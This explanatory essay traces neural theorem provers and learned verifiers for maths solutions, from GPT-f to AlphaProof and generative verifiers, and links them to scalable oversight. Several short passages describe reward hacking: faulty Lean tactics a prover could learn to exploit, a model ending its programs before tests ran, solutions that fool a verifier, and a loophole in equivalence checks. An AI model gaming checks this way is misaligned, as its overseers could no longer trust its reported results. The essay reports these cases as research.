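A proof checker requires statements and proofs to be written in a formal language such as Metamath or Lean. Only a small part of the software, the kernel, has to be trusted. Metamath's kernel can be a program of several hundred lines, according to *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020), which describes OpenAI's prover, GPT-f. The proof steps can come from an unreliable source because the kernel checks the result.

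Provers usually work backwards from the statement to be proved, which is the first goal. A tactic replaces a goal with subgoals that together imply it, and the proof is complete when no subgoals remain. Metamath has only one kind of tactic, which applies a known theorem after substituting terms for its variables. Polu and Sutskever illustrate this tactic with a proof of 3 + 2 = 5, using a library that defines 4 as 3 + 1 and 5 as 4 + 1.

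- Goal: 3 + 2 = 5.
- Tactic: apply the theorem that two things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, with 4 + 1 as the thing in the middle.
- Subgoals: 3 + 2 = 4 + 1, and 4 + 1 = 5.

The second subgoal follows directly from the definition of 5. Proving the first involves writing 2 as 1 + 1, regrouping 3 + (1 + 1) as (3 + 1) + 1, and replacing 3 + 1 with 4.

The middle term, 4 + 1, appears nowhere in the goal, so the prover has to come up with it. Mechanical search is bad at this, which is why Polu and Sutskever turned to a language model. Suppose the model proposes 4 + 2 instead. The step is still valid, because 3 + 2 = 5 would follow if 3 + 2 = 4 + 2 and 4 + 2 = 5 were both true. The kernel therefore accepts it, but both subgoals are false and no amount of search will prove them. So even with an exact checker, a prover needs a learned verifier to estimate which goals are worth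 trying to prove.

### GPT-f

GPT-f was not the first neural prover to have such an estimate. Holophrasm (2016), also built for Metamath, used one network to judge how promising a goal was, another to choose a theorem and a third to generate the substitutions. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) points out that Holophrasm trained only once, on existing proofs, and never learned from its own. HOList (2019) was an environment for training provers in another formal language, HOL Light. Its prover, DeepHOL, chose from a restricted set of tactics and arguments.

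GPT-f replaced Holophrasm's three networks with a single language model that wrote the whole tactic as text. Its training data came from Metamath's main library, which has about 38,000 proofs and three million proof steps. It searched for proofs using best-first search, keeping a queue of open goals and repeatedly taking the most promising one. For each goal it sampled 32 tactics, discarded any that the checker rejected, and added the subgoals from the rest to the queue. Each search processed at most 128 goals.

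At first, the "most promising" goal was the one whose tactics had the highest combined probability under the model. If the model gave one tactic a probability of 0.5 and the next 0.2, the resulting subgoals scored 0.1. Every further step multiplies the score by a number below 1, so this ranking favours goals near the start, and the search tends to go broad instead of deep.

Polu and Sutskever then trained a value function to do the ranking. They ran the prover on theorems from the training set and labelled every goal it visited according to whether the search went on to prove it. The same model learned to predict this label as a single token. If f(g) is the predicted probability that the prover can prove goal g, the value of g is

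V(g) = Π f(g′), multiplied over g and its siblings,

where siblings are the subgoals that the same tactic left behind. If a tactic leaves two subgoals with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, both get a value of 0.45, because proving one is useless without the other. A tactic that leaves a single subgoal at 0.6 is a better bet.

These labels need no human work, but they aren't entirely accurate. A goal counts as a failure if the search didn't find a proof, even if one exists. The value function therefore learns which goals this prover is likely to prove, which is useful for guiding the search but isn't the same as learning which goals are true.

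After the team repeated the cycle of searching and retraining twice, the model with 700 million parameters proved 47.21% of about 1,000 validation theorems, up from 42.56%. It reached only 43.15% when the team added newly found proofs to its training data without using a value function, so nearly all of the improvement came from the value function. A model with 160 million parameters gained more from its own proofs, going from 34.79% to 38.34% without a value function and to 40.70% with one.

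In the final evaluation, GPT-f proved 56.22% of a separate set of test theorems, compared with 21.16% for MetaGen-IL, the best earlier system. The validation results show roughly where the gain came from.

| System | Theorems proved |
| --- | --- |
| MetaGen-IL | 21.16% |
| Language model, 160 million parameters | 28.96% |
| Language model, 700 million parameters | 31.58% |
| The same, first trained on web text, code and mathematics | 42.56% |
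| After two rounds with the value function | 47.21% |
| With 32 attempts per theorem instead of 4, and longer searches | 56.50% |

The value function accounts for about 4 of the 35 points, fewer than the general training (11) or the additional search (9). The split would have been somewhat different if the team had added the parts in a different order. More attempts help this much here only because the checker is exact.

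GPT-f also found shorter proofs of theorems already in the Metamath library. The library's volunteer maintainers accepted 23 of these proofs, and didn't need to know anything about the model to do so. Polu and Sutskever believed this was the first time a mathematical community had adopted proofs from a deep learning system.

Polu and Sutskever explicitly connected theorem proving to game programs, writing that "the game of Go is a miniature formal system". Both offer an automatic test of success and a way to generate more training data, and Polu and Sutskever hoped that AlphaZero's success would carry over to theorem proving.

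### A curriculum in place of an opponent

Theorem proving differs from Go in where the training problems come from. A Go program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength, but a prover faces a fixed list of theorems, and if all of them are too hard, it finds no proofs to learn from. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) argued in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* that self-play mainly serves to supply problems of suitable difficulty, and that a large collection of easy and hard statements could do this instead. The statements don't need to come with proofs, because the prover finds those itself.

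The team tested this with 5,600 computer-generated inequalities at seven levels of difficulty. A prover that retrained on its own proofs eventually solved six problems at the hardest level, while one that made the same number of attempts at each problem without retraining solved none. The model evidently learned something from the proofs of easier inequalities that it needed for the harder ones.

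For competition mathematics, the team wrote formal versions of 327 textbook exercises by hand and added them to the inequalities and to theorems from Lean's library. The target was miniF2F, a benchmark with 244 test problems from school competitions. The resulting prover solved 34.5% of the test problems with eight attempts each, up from 29.2% for the previous best system, and 36.6% with 64 attempts. It proved only 100 of the 327 exercises, so most of them were too hard to supply any proofs.

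This prover worked in Lean, where proofs are typically a tenth as long as in Metamath because a single tactic can do a whole calculation. Its value function estimated how long a goal's proof would be rather than whether the search would find one, which raised success on library theorems only from 55.6% to 56.3%. The subject matter made a much larger difference. After a first round of training on proofs and goals from the library, with the value function guiding the search, success rose from 46.7% to 56.3% on new library theorems but only from 28.4% to 28.5% on competition problems. A learned verifier that works well on one kind of mathematics may be nearly useless on another, even in the same formal language.

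(Polu and colleagues credit expert iteration to DeepMind's AlphaZero paper, and not to the Hex team that named it. A citation shows where a team learned of an idea, or where it thinks the idea came from, but it is an unreliable guide to who had it first.)

### Searching for whole proofs

GPT-f's formula for V(g) accounts only for a goal's siblings, although the search must also prove any siblings of the parent goal. Lample and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built a prover that scores the proof as a whole. Starting from the theorem, it picks a tactic, then a tactic for each subgoal, and so on until it has a partial proof tree whose branches end in goals it hasn't yet explored. It tries tactics on all of these goals at once and multiplies their values to score the theorem. If one branch is already proved (1) and two others have estimated chances of 0.8 and 0.5, the theorem gets 0.4. The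 search averages these scores over many trees, much as AlphaGo averaged its simulations. Multiplying the values assumes that the subgoals are independent, an assumption the team made for simplicity.

The prover also trained continuously while it searched, rather than in separate rounds. It proved 72.4% of Metamath test theorems within 32 attempts, compared with 56.2% for GPT-f, though the two were tested on different random selections of theorems. The margin was smaller on miniF2F, at 41.0% against 36.6%.

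Lample and colleagues also varied how they trained the value function, which they called the critic. The last column is for Equations, an environment they built for proving mathematical identities.

| Critic | Metamath, test theorems | Equations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graded estimates for unsolved goals | 57.4% | 78.1% |
| Every unsolved goal labelled 0 | 57.4% | 63.1% |
| None | 52.2% | 65.6% |

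In Equations, a critic trained to treat every unsolved goal as a failure did slightly worse than no critic. Identities such as the formula for tan(3x) could take over 100 steps to prove, so early searches would have left many provable goals unsolved. A critic that learned to score these goals at zero would then have steered later searches away from them. On Metamath, treating unsolved goals as failures did not measurably hurt the test result.

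### AlphaProof

DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, by Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, described the method in *Nature* in November 2025. Several team members, including Thomas Hubert, Julian Schrittwieser and David Silver, had worked on AlphaZero, and AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's loop to Lean. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how much work a goal still needs. A tree search uses both to find proofs, and the network then trains on those proofs.

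AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic, which trains it to find short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal, AlphaProof scores the goal by its longest branch, rather than adding up the subgoals' scores or multiplying probabilities, as its predecessors did. If one subgoal needs three tactics and another eight, the goal is worth −8, not −11. This rewards splitting problems into parts of similar difficulty.

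To get enough problems, the team trained a version of Google's Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model produced several translations of each, about 80 million formal statements in total. Many didn't match the original problem, but this hardly mattered for training, because AlphaProof spent half its attempts trying to disprove statements. If a bad translation produced the statement that every odd number is prime, the system could disprove it with 9 and learn from the disproof. Judging proofs was easy, but translating the problems used about 100,000 chip-days of computing, more than the 80,000 used for the main reinforcement learning.

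For problems it still couldn't solve, AlphaProof continued training at test time. Gemini generated hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results, and a copy of the prover was trained on them.

| Computing per problem | Past Olympiad problems, without geometry | Putnam problems (undergraduate competition) |
| --- | --- | --- |
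| Search, 2 minutes on one chip | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 chip-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 chip-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 chip-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row uses a thousand times as much computing as the second, so the table doesn't show that training on variants is better than searching for longer. Lengthening the search from 2 minutes to 12 hours added about 4 points for every tenfold increase. At that rate, 500 days of search would have added 12 points on the Olympiad problems and 13 or 14 on the Putnam ones, compared with the 14.6 and 16.7 that training on variants added. The real advantage of training is probably larger, since gains from search tend to shrink once the easier problems are solved, but Hubert and colleagues didn't report a search that long.

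At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved neither combinatorics problem, and it needed two to three days for each problem it solved, whereas contestants have hours.

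Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Some problems required an answer as well as a proof, such as all the functions with a certain property, so the team had Gemini propose hundreds of candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones, then tried to prove the rest. This is reranking with an exact verifier, and it worked because a wrong answer, once written in Lean, becomes a false statement that the prover can refute.

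### Provers in 2026

Hubert and colleagues compare AlphaProof's 56.1% on PutnamBench with the results of only two other provers, Kimina-Prover Preview (1.6%) and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (5.3%). Less than a year after their paper appeared, PutnamBench no longer distinguished between the best systems. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists five systems on the benchmark's public leaderboard at the end of September with reported proofs of all 672 problems in Lean: Aleph Prover, Humanfia, Midas Prover, and systems from NEAR AI and Forall.

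The developers reported these scores themselves, but anyone with the proof files can check them in Lean, so the scores are harder to inflate than most. They may still overstate how well the provers would do on new mathematics, because solutions to past Putnam exams are easy to find in ordinary language, and a model that had read one would only need to translate it into Lean. Other recent work, including *NanoProof* (2026) and *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), focuses on efficiency.

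Provers might learn more from each search if training used more than the final verdict. Lean checks every tactic, but passing that check is weak evidence that a step is useful, because Lean also accepts valid steps that lead nowhere. Whether the search went on to prove each subgoal is more informative. Lample and colleagues compared training on the shortest proof of the original theorem with training on the shortest proofs of all the goals the search had solved. The extra proofs raised success in the Equations environment from 71.3% to 78.1%. On Metamath they raised the test score from 57.4% to 58.8% but lowered the validation score from 68.6% to 65.0%. Training on every heavily visited position, as AlphaZero does, whether or not it led to a proof, gave the worst results in both environments.

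So signals from parts of a proof can help, though not reliably. AlphaProof discarded its failed attempts. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) returns to such signals, using Lean to check the reasoning process during reinforcement learning.

### Why they built provers

Polu and Sutskever chose theorem proving as a way to study reasoning, partly because proofs can be checked quickly. They thought an advance in theorem proving would be an advance in reasoning more broadly. Their survey of earlier work covers theorem proving and language models and mentions no alignment research. The 2022 sequel gives much the same reason and adds software verification as a possible use.

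Lample and colleagues were more concerned with mathematics itself. They wanted to reduce the labour of formalising proofs, which had taken over 20 person-years for the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres. They also describe a problem oversight researchers would recognise, that some proofs are now so involved that only a handful of specialists can check them, and errors have gone unnoticed for years. They mention mathematicians who hope computers can do the checking.

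Trust is more prominent in the AlphaProof paper. Hubert and colleagues write that techniques for checking informal reasoning rely on known answers or on systems that can't be fully trusted, and they present formal verification as a foundation for AI agents "whose reasoning process and outputs can be trusted". When Google DeepMind (2024) announced the same system, it wrote instead about artificial general intelligence opening up new frontiers in science and technology. The difference shows how much a stated purpose depends on the audience. In the paper, trust means confidence that a proof is correct, not confidence that a system won't work against its users.

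Yet the result achieves much of what scalable oversight aims for, at least in mathematics. Many of the proofs that Hubert and colleagues print are dense strings of symbols that even a mathematician would struggle to follow, but the checker can verify them without anyone having to do so. Oversight research very probably had no part in this. Automated theorem proving dates from the 1950s, mathematicians and computer scientists had built the checkers for their own reasons, and the provers' developers cited AlphaZero and expert iteration as their inspiration. GPT-f is also relevant to learned verifiers. A year before Cobbe and colleagues did something similar for school arithmetic, OpenAI had used automatic labels to train a language model to predict from unfinished work whether an attempt would succeed.

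### Axioms and faulty tactics

A proof establishes its conclusion only if its assumptions hold. Lean lets users add axioms, which it accepts without proof, and has a placeholder called "sorry" for a missing piece of an argument. Slides from a course at the Hanoi mathematics institute VIASM (2026) warn that a proof without "sorry" can still depend on extra assumptions, and recommend a command that lists the axioms used. GPT-f's team compared its shortened proofs with the originals to make sure that none was shorter merely because it assumed more.

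AlphaProof's training environment contained an axiom that could prove anything. Under this axiom, a claim is true if assuming it leads to a contradiction, when it should be false. Assuming that 1 = 2 leads to a contradiction, so the axiom would prove that 1 = 2. The team added it for internal bookkeeping, so that the system could switch from proving a statement to disproving it, and limited its visibility to discourage other uses. They also ran every finished proof through the standard version of Lean and separately checked that it used only Lean's three usual axioms.

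That last step also guarded against other mistakes. The team had altered Lean to make training faster and more stable, for example by limiting the size of the numbers it would handle. Polu and Sutskever had likewise written their own Metamath checker, but made it export proofs in the official format so that independent checkers could confirm them. Both precautions are practical because checking a formal proof takes little compute. A team can use fast, heavily modified software for millions of attempts and an unmodified kernel for the few results it reports.

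Lample and colleagues found that Lean's tactics, which are ordinary programs, sometimes produced incorrect proofs that were left for the kernel to reject later. Such a proof would look finished to anyone who checked only the list of open goals, so the team called the kernel after every tactic. If they had rewarded the prover whenever the list was empty, it could have learned to use the faulty tactics, much as OpenAI's model learned to end its programs before the tests had run.

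### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof assistant's kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. The university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* calls this the one thing that a proof assistant cannot guarantee. The problem has already affected published results. Polu and colleagues' prover solved a problem adapted from the 1961 Olympiad, but they warn in a footnote that the formal version in miniF2F was much weaker than the original. The proof was valid, but someone who read only the results table would overestimate the achievement. Hubert and colleagues later used a corrected version of miniF2F and advise caution in comparing their results with earlier ones.

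Formal languages have conventions that make such slips easy. One problem that AlphaProof solved, from the 2000 Putnam exam, concerns infinite series of positive numbers that add up to a positive number A. The task is to find what the squares of those numbers can add up to, and the answer is anything strictly between 0 and A². In ordinary mathematics, a series such as 1 + 1 + 1 + … has no sum, but Lean gives it the sum 0. This is harmless when A is positive, and AlphaProof's proof relies on that condition to rule out series without a sum. Suppose a translator had also allowed A to be 0. In ordinary mathematics the answer would still be correct, because positive numbers can't add up to 0 and there are no values strictly between 0 and 0. In Lean, however, 1 + 1 + 1 + … would count as a series that adds up to 0, and its squares would also add up to 0, so the statement would be false.

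A prover can expose this kind of error by disproving the statement. The opposite error, a statement that is too weak, is harder to notice because the statement can still be proved. In the extreme case, its conditions contradict each other. If a theorem begins "let n be a whole number greater than 5 and less than 3", the checker will accept a proof of any conclusion. The Hanoi slides describe a related risk in a project that formalised an entire research paper. Some of its corollaries depend on a condition that the project hasn't shown anything to satisfy, so they are sound but may not apply to anything.

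Machine translation makes this a practical concern. Before the 2024 Olympiad, DeepMind's translator correctly translated 60% of a sample of 50 Olympiad problems on its first attempt, as judged by Lean experts. Its accuracy was 81.3% in algebra but only 33.3% in combinatorics. The wrong translations were still usable for training, because the checker's result is correct for the formal statement even when that statement doesn't match the original problem. They would have been useless for entering the competition, which is presumably why people wrote the formal statements for it.

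The team automated part of the check. For problems that experts had already translated, a weak version of AlphaProof tried to prove that the machine's translation was equivalent to the expert's, and the translator then trained on the translations that passed. This method needs a trusted translation to begin with. It also has a loophole. Any two true statements are equivalent in the sense that Lean uses, so "2 + 2 = 4" is equivalent to "there are infinitely many primes". A prover that can prove both statements separately could therefore certify a translation unrelated to the original. Stronger provers are more likely to do this, which makes the test less reliable as provers improve, unless someone also restricts how they may prove the equivalence.

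## Learned verifiers that rank whole solutions to maths problems

A proof checker can't check the solution to a school problem written in ordinary words until somebody translates it into a formal language, and an answer key works only for problems whose answers are already known. In autumn 2021, two teams published similar methods for getting around these limits. Both used the answers to a set of training problems to label many attempts as right or wrong, then trained a verifier to predict the labels. The verifier could then choose among attempts at new problems.

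### Ranking equations

*Generate & Rank* (Shen, Yin and colleagues, September 2021), from Peking University and Huawei, describes a system that answers each problem with a mathematical expression. In one example, 12 workers complete a project in 25 days, and the problem asks how many workers would complete it in 20 days. The correct expression is 25 × 12 / 20, which gives 15. Swapping two of the numbers gives 25 × 20 / 12, or about 42. A generator trained only on correct expressions is not explicitly trained to distinguish them from near misses like this one, so the team added a ranker.

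1. They trained a language model, mBART, to produce the right expression for each training problem.
2. For each problem they collected the model's ten most probable expressions and made more by altering the right one. They labelled every expression by whether it gave the right number.
3. They trained the model to generate and to rank at the same time, collecting new expressions after every pass through the data.

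The alterations replaced a number or an operator, deleted a term, expanded a number into a small calculation, or swapped the two sides of an operation. Some altered expressions are still correct, such as 12 × 25 changed to 25 × 12, so the team labelled them by calculating their values.

The generator and the ranker shared one network and one loss,

J = J_gen + J_rank.

J_gen is the average of −log P(S) over the correct expressions S, where P(S) is the probability the generator assigns to S. J_rank is the average of −log r over correct expressions and −log(1 − r) over wrong ones, where r is the ranker's estimate of the probability that an expression is correct. A wrong expression with r = 0.9 adds 2.3 to the sum before averaging, while one with r = 0.1 adds 0.1.

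On Math23K, a set of about 23,000 Chinese problems, the system solved 85.4%, compared with 80.8% for mBART trained only to generate. The jointly trained model solved 83.4% without its ranker, so 2.6 of the 4.6 points came from a better generator and 2.0 from choosing among its outputs. Accuracy rose more on problems that needed more operations, from 90.2% to 90.8% where the answer took one and from 71.2% to 79.1% where it took three.

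Accuracy depended heavily on which wrong expressions the ranker was trained on. Training it on expressions taken at random from the training data reduced accuracy to 75.2%, which is worse than using no ranker. Training it on the generator's own expressions gave 84.2%, and adding the altered ones raised this to 85.4%. Random expressions are usually wrong in obvious ways, so a ranker trained on them learns little about the mistakes it will see in use.

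### Ranking written solutions

A month later, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published a paper on verifiers for solutions written in sentences. They also released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They trained on 7,500 of these and tested on the other thousand.

1. They trained a generator on human-written solutions for two passes through the data.
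2. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, about 750,000 in all, and labelled each by its final answer alone.
3. They trained a separate verifier on these labels for one pass, starting from a copy of the generator.

The wrong examples were the samples that missed the right answer, so the team needed a generator whose samples varied. Longer training kept improving the generator's single best guess but made its samples more alike, which reduced the chance that any of the 100 was right. The team therefore stopped training after two passes.

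The verifier gave a score v after every token. Training minimised the average of

(v − z)²,

where z is 1 if the solution reached the right answer and 0 if it didn't, plus the usual loss for predicting the next token. Replacing the squared error with the kind of loss that Shen and colleagues used made almost no difference.

| | Shen and colleagues | Cobbe and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published | September 2021 | October 2021 |
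| What the verifier ranks | Expressions | Written solutions |
| Source of wrong examples | The generator's most probable expressions, and altered right ones | Random samples from the generator |
| Verifier | Shares a network with the generator | Separate network |
| Candidates at run time | 10 | 100 |
| Main result | 80.8% to 85.4% on Math23K | About the same gain as a 30-fold larger model on GSM8K |

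The 30-fold figure comes from a 6-billion-parameter model that, with a verifier, slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one. But writing and scoring 100 solutions with two small models takes roughly seven times as much computing as writing one with the large model.

The two papers differ on whether the generator and verifier should share a network. Cobbe and colleagues kept them separate to stop the generator from overfitting, though they thought that combining the two should be possible. In the earlier paper, training the generator and ranker separately lowered accuracy by 2.2 points.

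### Four attempts at one problem

Suppose a baker makes 4 trays of 6 rolls and sells 10 rolls. How many are left? The generator produces four solutions, and a partly trained verifier scores them. (The scores are invented.)

| Solution | Answer | Label | Verifier's score | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. 4 × 6 = 24, and 24 − 10 = 14 | 14 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| B. 4 + 10 = 14 | 14 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
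| C. 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| D. 4 × 6 = 24, and 24 + 10 = 34 | 34 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

At run time the verifier picks A. In training, B accounts for three quarters of the total error. B should get a low score, because adding trays to rolls makes no sense, but its answer is right, so training pushes its score up.

Problems where the same method gives a wrong answer push the score back down. The squared error is smallest when the score equals the average label of similar solutions. If adding unlike quantities gives the right answer on one problem in twenty, the best score for such a solution is 0.05. A verifier can therefore learn something about reasoning from final answers alone, as long as bad methods usually fail. But it can't learn that a method is bad if the method nearly always works on the training problems.

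Cobbe and colleagues include a real case like B, in which the final answer was right but the explanation was faulty, and the verifier gave the solution a low score. It is one of five hand-picked examples, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

### A score after every token

Solutions A and D are identical up to "4 × 6 = 24", yet A's label is 1 and D's is 0. If half of all solutions that start this way end up right, the verifier does best by giving 0.5 at that point. After "24 + 10" the score should drop sharply. The verifier is therefore estimating

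v ≈ P(the final answer will be right, given the problem and the text so far),

which is why the team said it could be viewed as a value function. Like AlphaGo's value network, it learns from the actual result, and its estimate depends on who plays on from there. A better generator would finish more of these solutions correctly, so the same half-written text would deserve a higher score. Unlike AlphaGo, the team didn't use the estimates to steer the search and only ranked finished solutions.

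Predicting the result from a partial solution is harder than judging a whole one, and the verifier that scored every token learned more slowly than one that scored only the end. It still ended up better, because the other soon began to overfit. The team's explanation was that a verifier that scores only the end can do well in training by memorising the answers, since the 750,000 training solutions covered only 7,500 problems. Those answers are no use on a new problem. Remembering an answer helps less before it appears in the solution, so scoring every token pushes the verifier to judge the reasoning.

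Much of this advantage seems to be protection against overfitting. When the team used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, the verifier that scored only the end of a solution reached a similar level. Even so, two years later, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) found in *TinyGSM* that training on a label for every token worked consistently better than training on one label for the whole solution. Their models were much smaller and wrote solutions as Python programs. They also showed a correct program whose final score was right but whose token scores looked strange, and suspected that the verifier had learned patterns that might not hold elsewhere.

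### When more samples do harm

Increasing the number of solutions from 100 to 400 improved the results of OpenAI's smaller model, but beyond 400 they got worse. The team thought the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" eventually outweighed the benefit of a wider search.

Such a peak can arise in a simple model. Suppose that on a hard problem 1% of samples are right, and one in 10,000 is wrong but scores higher than any right one. All other wrong samples score low. The verifier then picks a right solution if the batch contains at least one and none of the high-scoring wrong ones.

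| Samples | Chance that the verifier picks a right solution |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 400 | 94% |
| 3,200 | 73% |

With few samples the main risk is having no right solution to pick, and with many it is having one that fools the verifier.

The team partly remedied this by having several of the top-ranked solutions vote on the answer. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200. In the model above, a batch of 3,200 contains about 32 right solutions and rarely more than one wrong solution that the verifier ranks highly, so the right answer easily wins a vote among the top 30. The vote fails if the verifier ranks many wrong solutions highly and they agree on an answer.

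The mistakes of OpenAI's verifier suggest that it checked solutions rather loosely. In one printed example, the verifier missed that a solution had subtracted 400 from the price of the wrong jewel. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which the team took as a sign that the verifier often relied on coarse rules of thumb.

Liu and colleagues found the opposite. With their largest verifier, which had 1.3 billion parameters, a generator a tenth of its size solved 76.1% of problems, while the reverse pairing solved 71.7%. One likely reason is that all their generators had trained on 12.3 million synthetic problems with solutions by GPT-3.5, so making the generator larger helped less. Without a verifier, the 125-million-parameter generator already solved 63.1% and the largest of the three solved 68.2%. Whether to enlarge the generator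 or the verifier probably depends on which one is limiting accuracy.

### Counting answers instead

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (March 2022), Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google got large gains without a verifier. They sampled 40 solutions per problem and returned the most common final answer. Minimum Bayes risk decoding reduces to this majority vote when solutions are compared only by their final answers. The team called their method "far simpler" than training a verifier, and it needed only eight worked examples in the prompt.

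On GSM8K, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues list this beside results for OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter generator, which scored 35% alone and 55% with a verifier of the same size. But PaLM already scored 56.5% without voting, so these scores don't show that voting beats a verifier. The gains are a better comparison, at about 18 points for voting and 20 for the verifier, though the models were very different.

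Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model could rank its own solutions by the probability it gave them, as Meena had done with replies in conversation. This helped much less than voting. Weighting the votes by probability per token didn't help, because the model gave right and wrong solutions nearly the same probability. They thought this was why earlier teams had needed to train rerankers.

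In the example with the rolls, 14 wins with two votes, one of which comes from the nonsense in B, because voting ignores the reasoning. Voting works because wrong solutions tend to give many different answers, so the right answer can win even if most samples are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time.

The textbook also states that accuracy always rises with the number of samples, but this isn't true of every problem. Suppose that 40% of samples give the right answer and 45% share one wrong answer. A single sample is right 40% of the time, but a vote over many samples will almost always be wrong. A good verifier could still pick out the right answer. Liu and colleagues ran into this problem with voting. It did little for their small models, and they noted that samples can agree confidently on a wrong answer.

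Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, so it works for numbers but not directly for essays or proofs, and it can't return an answer that appears in only one sample in a hundred. But it needs no training, and most of its benefit comes from the first five or ten samples. Wang and colleagues also found that answers with more agreement were more often right, so the size of the majority is useful too.

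### What the two teams wanted

Shen and colleagues gave a technical reason for their ranker, which was that expressions are "prone to minor mistakes" that the usual training doesn't explicitly address. They hoped to try the method next on summaries and translations. They cited no alignment research, and nothing in the paper suggests they had supervision of AI in mind.

OpenAI's reasons were also about performance. Cobbe and colleagues observed that language models "have no mechanism to correct their own errors" while writing a solution. In its announcement, OpenAI said the work mattered because AI was "still quite weak at commonsense multistep reasoning". Its system scored 55% on a test where a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 had scored 60%.

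The team did show some interest in understanding models. They preferred solutions written in sentences partly because people can follow them more easily, and they hoped the data would reveal something about models' "internal monologues". They also liked being able to see how the verifier's score changed from one token to the next. An alignment researcher would want all of this, but so would anyone trying to find out why a model makes mistakes in maths.

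Several people who worked on the 2021 verifiers also did alignment work. John Schulman co-wrote the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues that posed the problem of scalable oversight. He, Cobbe, Hesse, Hilton, Kosaraju and Nakano also worked on WebGPT. Cobbe, Kosaraju and Schulman later co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step* with Jan Leike. None of them appears to have said publicly that the 2021 verifiers were meant for alignment.

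Schulman's interest in oversight may have made him keener on verifiers. But this matters little for whether anyone would have built one, because Shen and colleagues had already published the central method, with no visible link to alignment. The two papers appeared a month apart, so both teams must have done most of their work before either could read the other's paper.

OpenAI's paper had more influence on later work. Liu and colleagues call it a direct inspiration, and GSM8K became a standard test. Without OpenAI, researchers would still have had a ranker trained on right and wrong answers, but they might have taken somewhat longer to apply one to solutions written in sentences, or to use so many samples. Any such delay would be the effect of OpenAI's work as a whole, and concern about oversight probably accounts for a small part of it.

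Alignment researchers later used the same kind of problem. In its work on prover-verifier games, OpenAI trained a model to solve school maths problems in a way that weaker models could check. The model improved half as much as it did when trained only for correct answers, but people could still judge its solutions accurately. OpenAI called closing this gap an important goal for alignment research.

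### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

The verifiers of 2021 produced only a score. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained language models to write out a check before giving a verdict. Their verifier goes through a solution step by step and then answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it is correct. The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 separately written checks.

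In one example, Tim cancels a $60 cable package. He pays $10 for Netflix and gets Hulu and Disney Plus, normally $10 each, at 20% off, so he saves $34. A generated solution treated $10 as the combined price of Hulu and Disney Plus, charged him $8 for both and answered 42. A verifier that only output a score gave this solution 0.999. A verifier that also wrote out its checks calculated that the two services should cost $16, and gave the solution 0.0015.

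Compared with using no verifier, choosing among samples with this verifier raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.0 Pro on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. The gain over older verifiers was smaller. On four sets of exam questions, from elementary arithmetic to abstract algebra, the new verifier led a score-only verifier by 0.5 to 3.5 points, with larger leads on harder material. A version that answered "Yes" or "No" without writing anything first was about as good as the older kind, so most of the improvement over older verifiers came from the written checks.

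Verifiers that write out their checks also use more compute. On competition problems, the new verifier needed only five samples to match the older one's result with 32, but it wrote 32 checks for each sample. That makes 160 written checks, compared with 32 quick scores from the older verifier.

Good training data for the checks was hard to get. If a team keeps every model-written check that reaches the right verdict, it will keep half of those that were pure guesses. Like solution B, these checks reach the right result without sound reasoning. Zhang and colleagues improved the checks by showing the model that wrote them another solution with the right answer. They also found that training one model to both solve problems and check solutions usually improved it at both, which agrees with Shen and colleagues' earlier findings on sharing a network.

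The stated purpose was again better reasoning, but here oversight research came first. Zhang and colleagues at DeepMind cite a 2022 paper by Saunders and colleagues, who had trained models at OpenAI to write critiques that help people evaluate AI output. Zhang's team presented its own advance as doing this without human-written critiques. The team could also have got the idea elsewhere, since by then writing out reasoning had improved language models at many other tasks.

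In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) also trained judges that reason in writing, and also called them GenRM. These judges picked the better of two replies, and the aim was to make AI-generated feedback match human judgement better. On data like their training data, where the preferences came from GPT-4 rather than from people, the best judge picked the preferred reply about 74% of the time. That was no better than an ordinary reward model, but the judges did better than the reward model on unfamiliar data. A judge trained only on its own reasoning that led to right verdicts scored 67.4%, about the same as before training. It reached 73.9% when training also contrasted that reasoning with reasoning that led to wrong verdicts.

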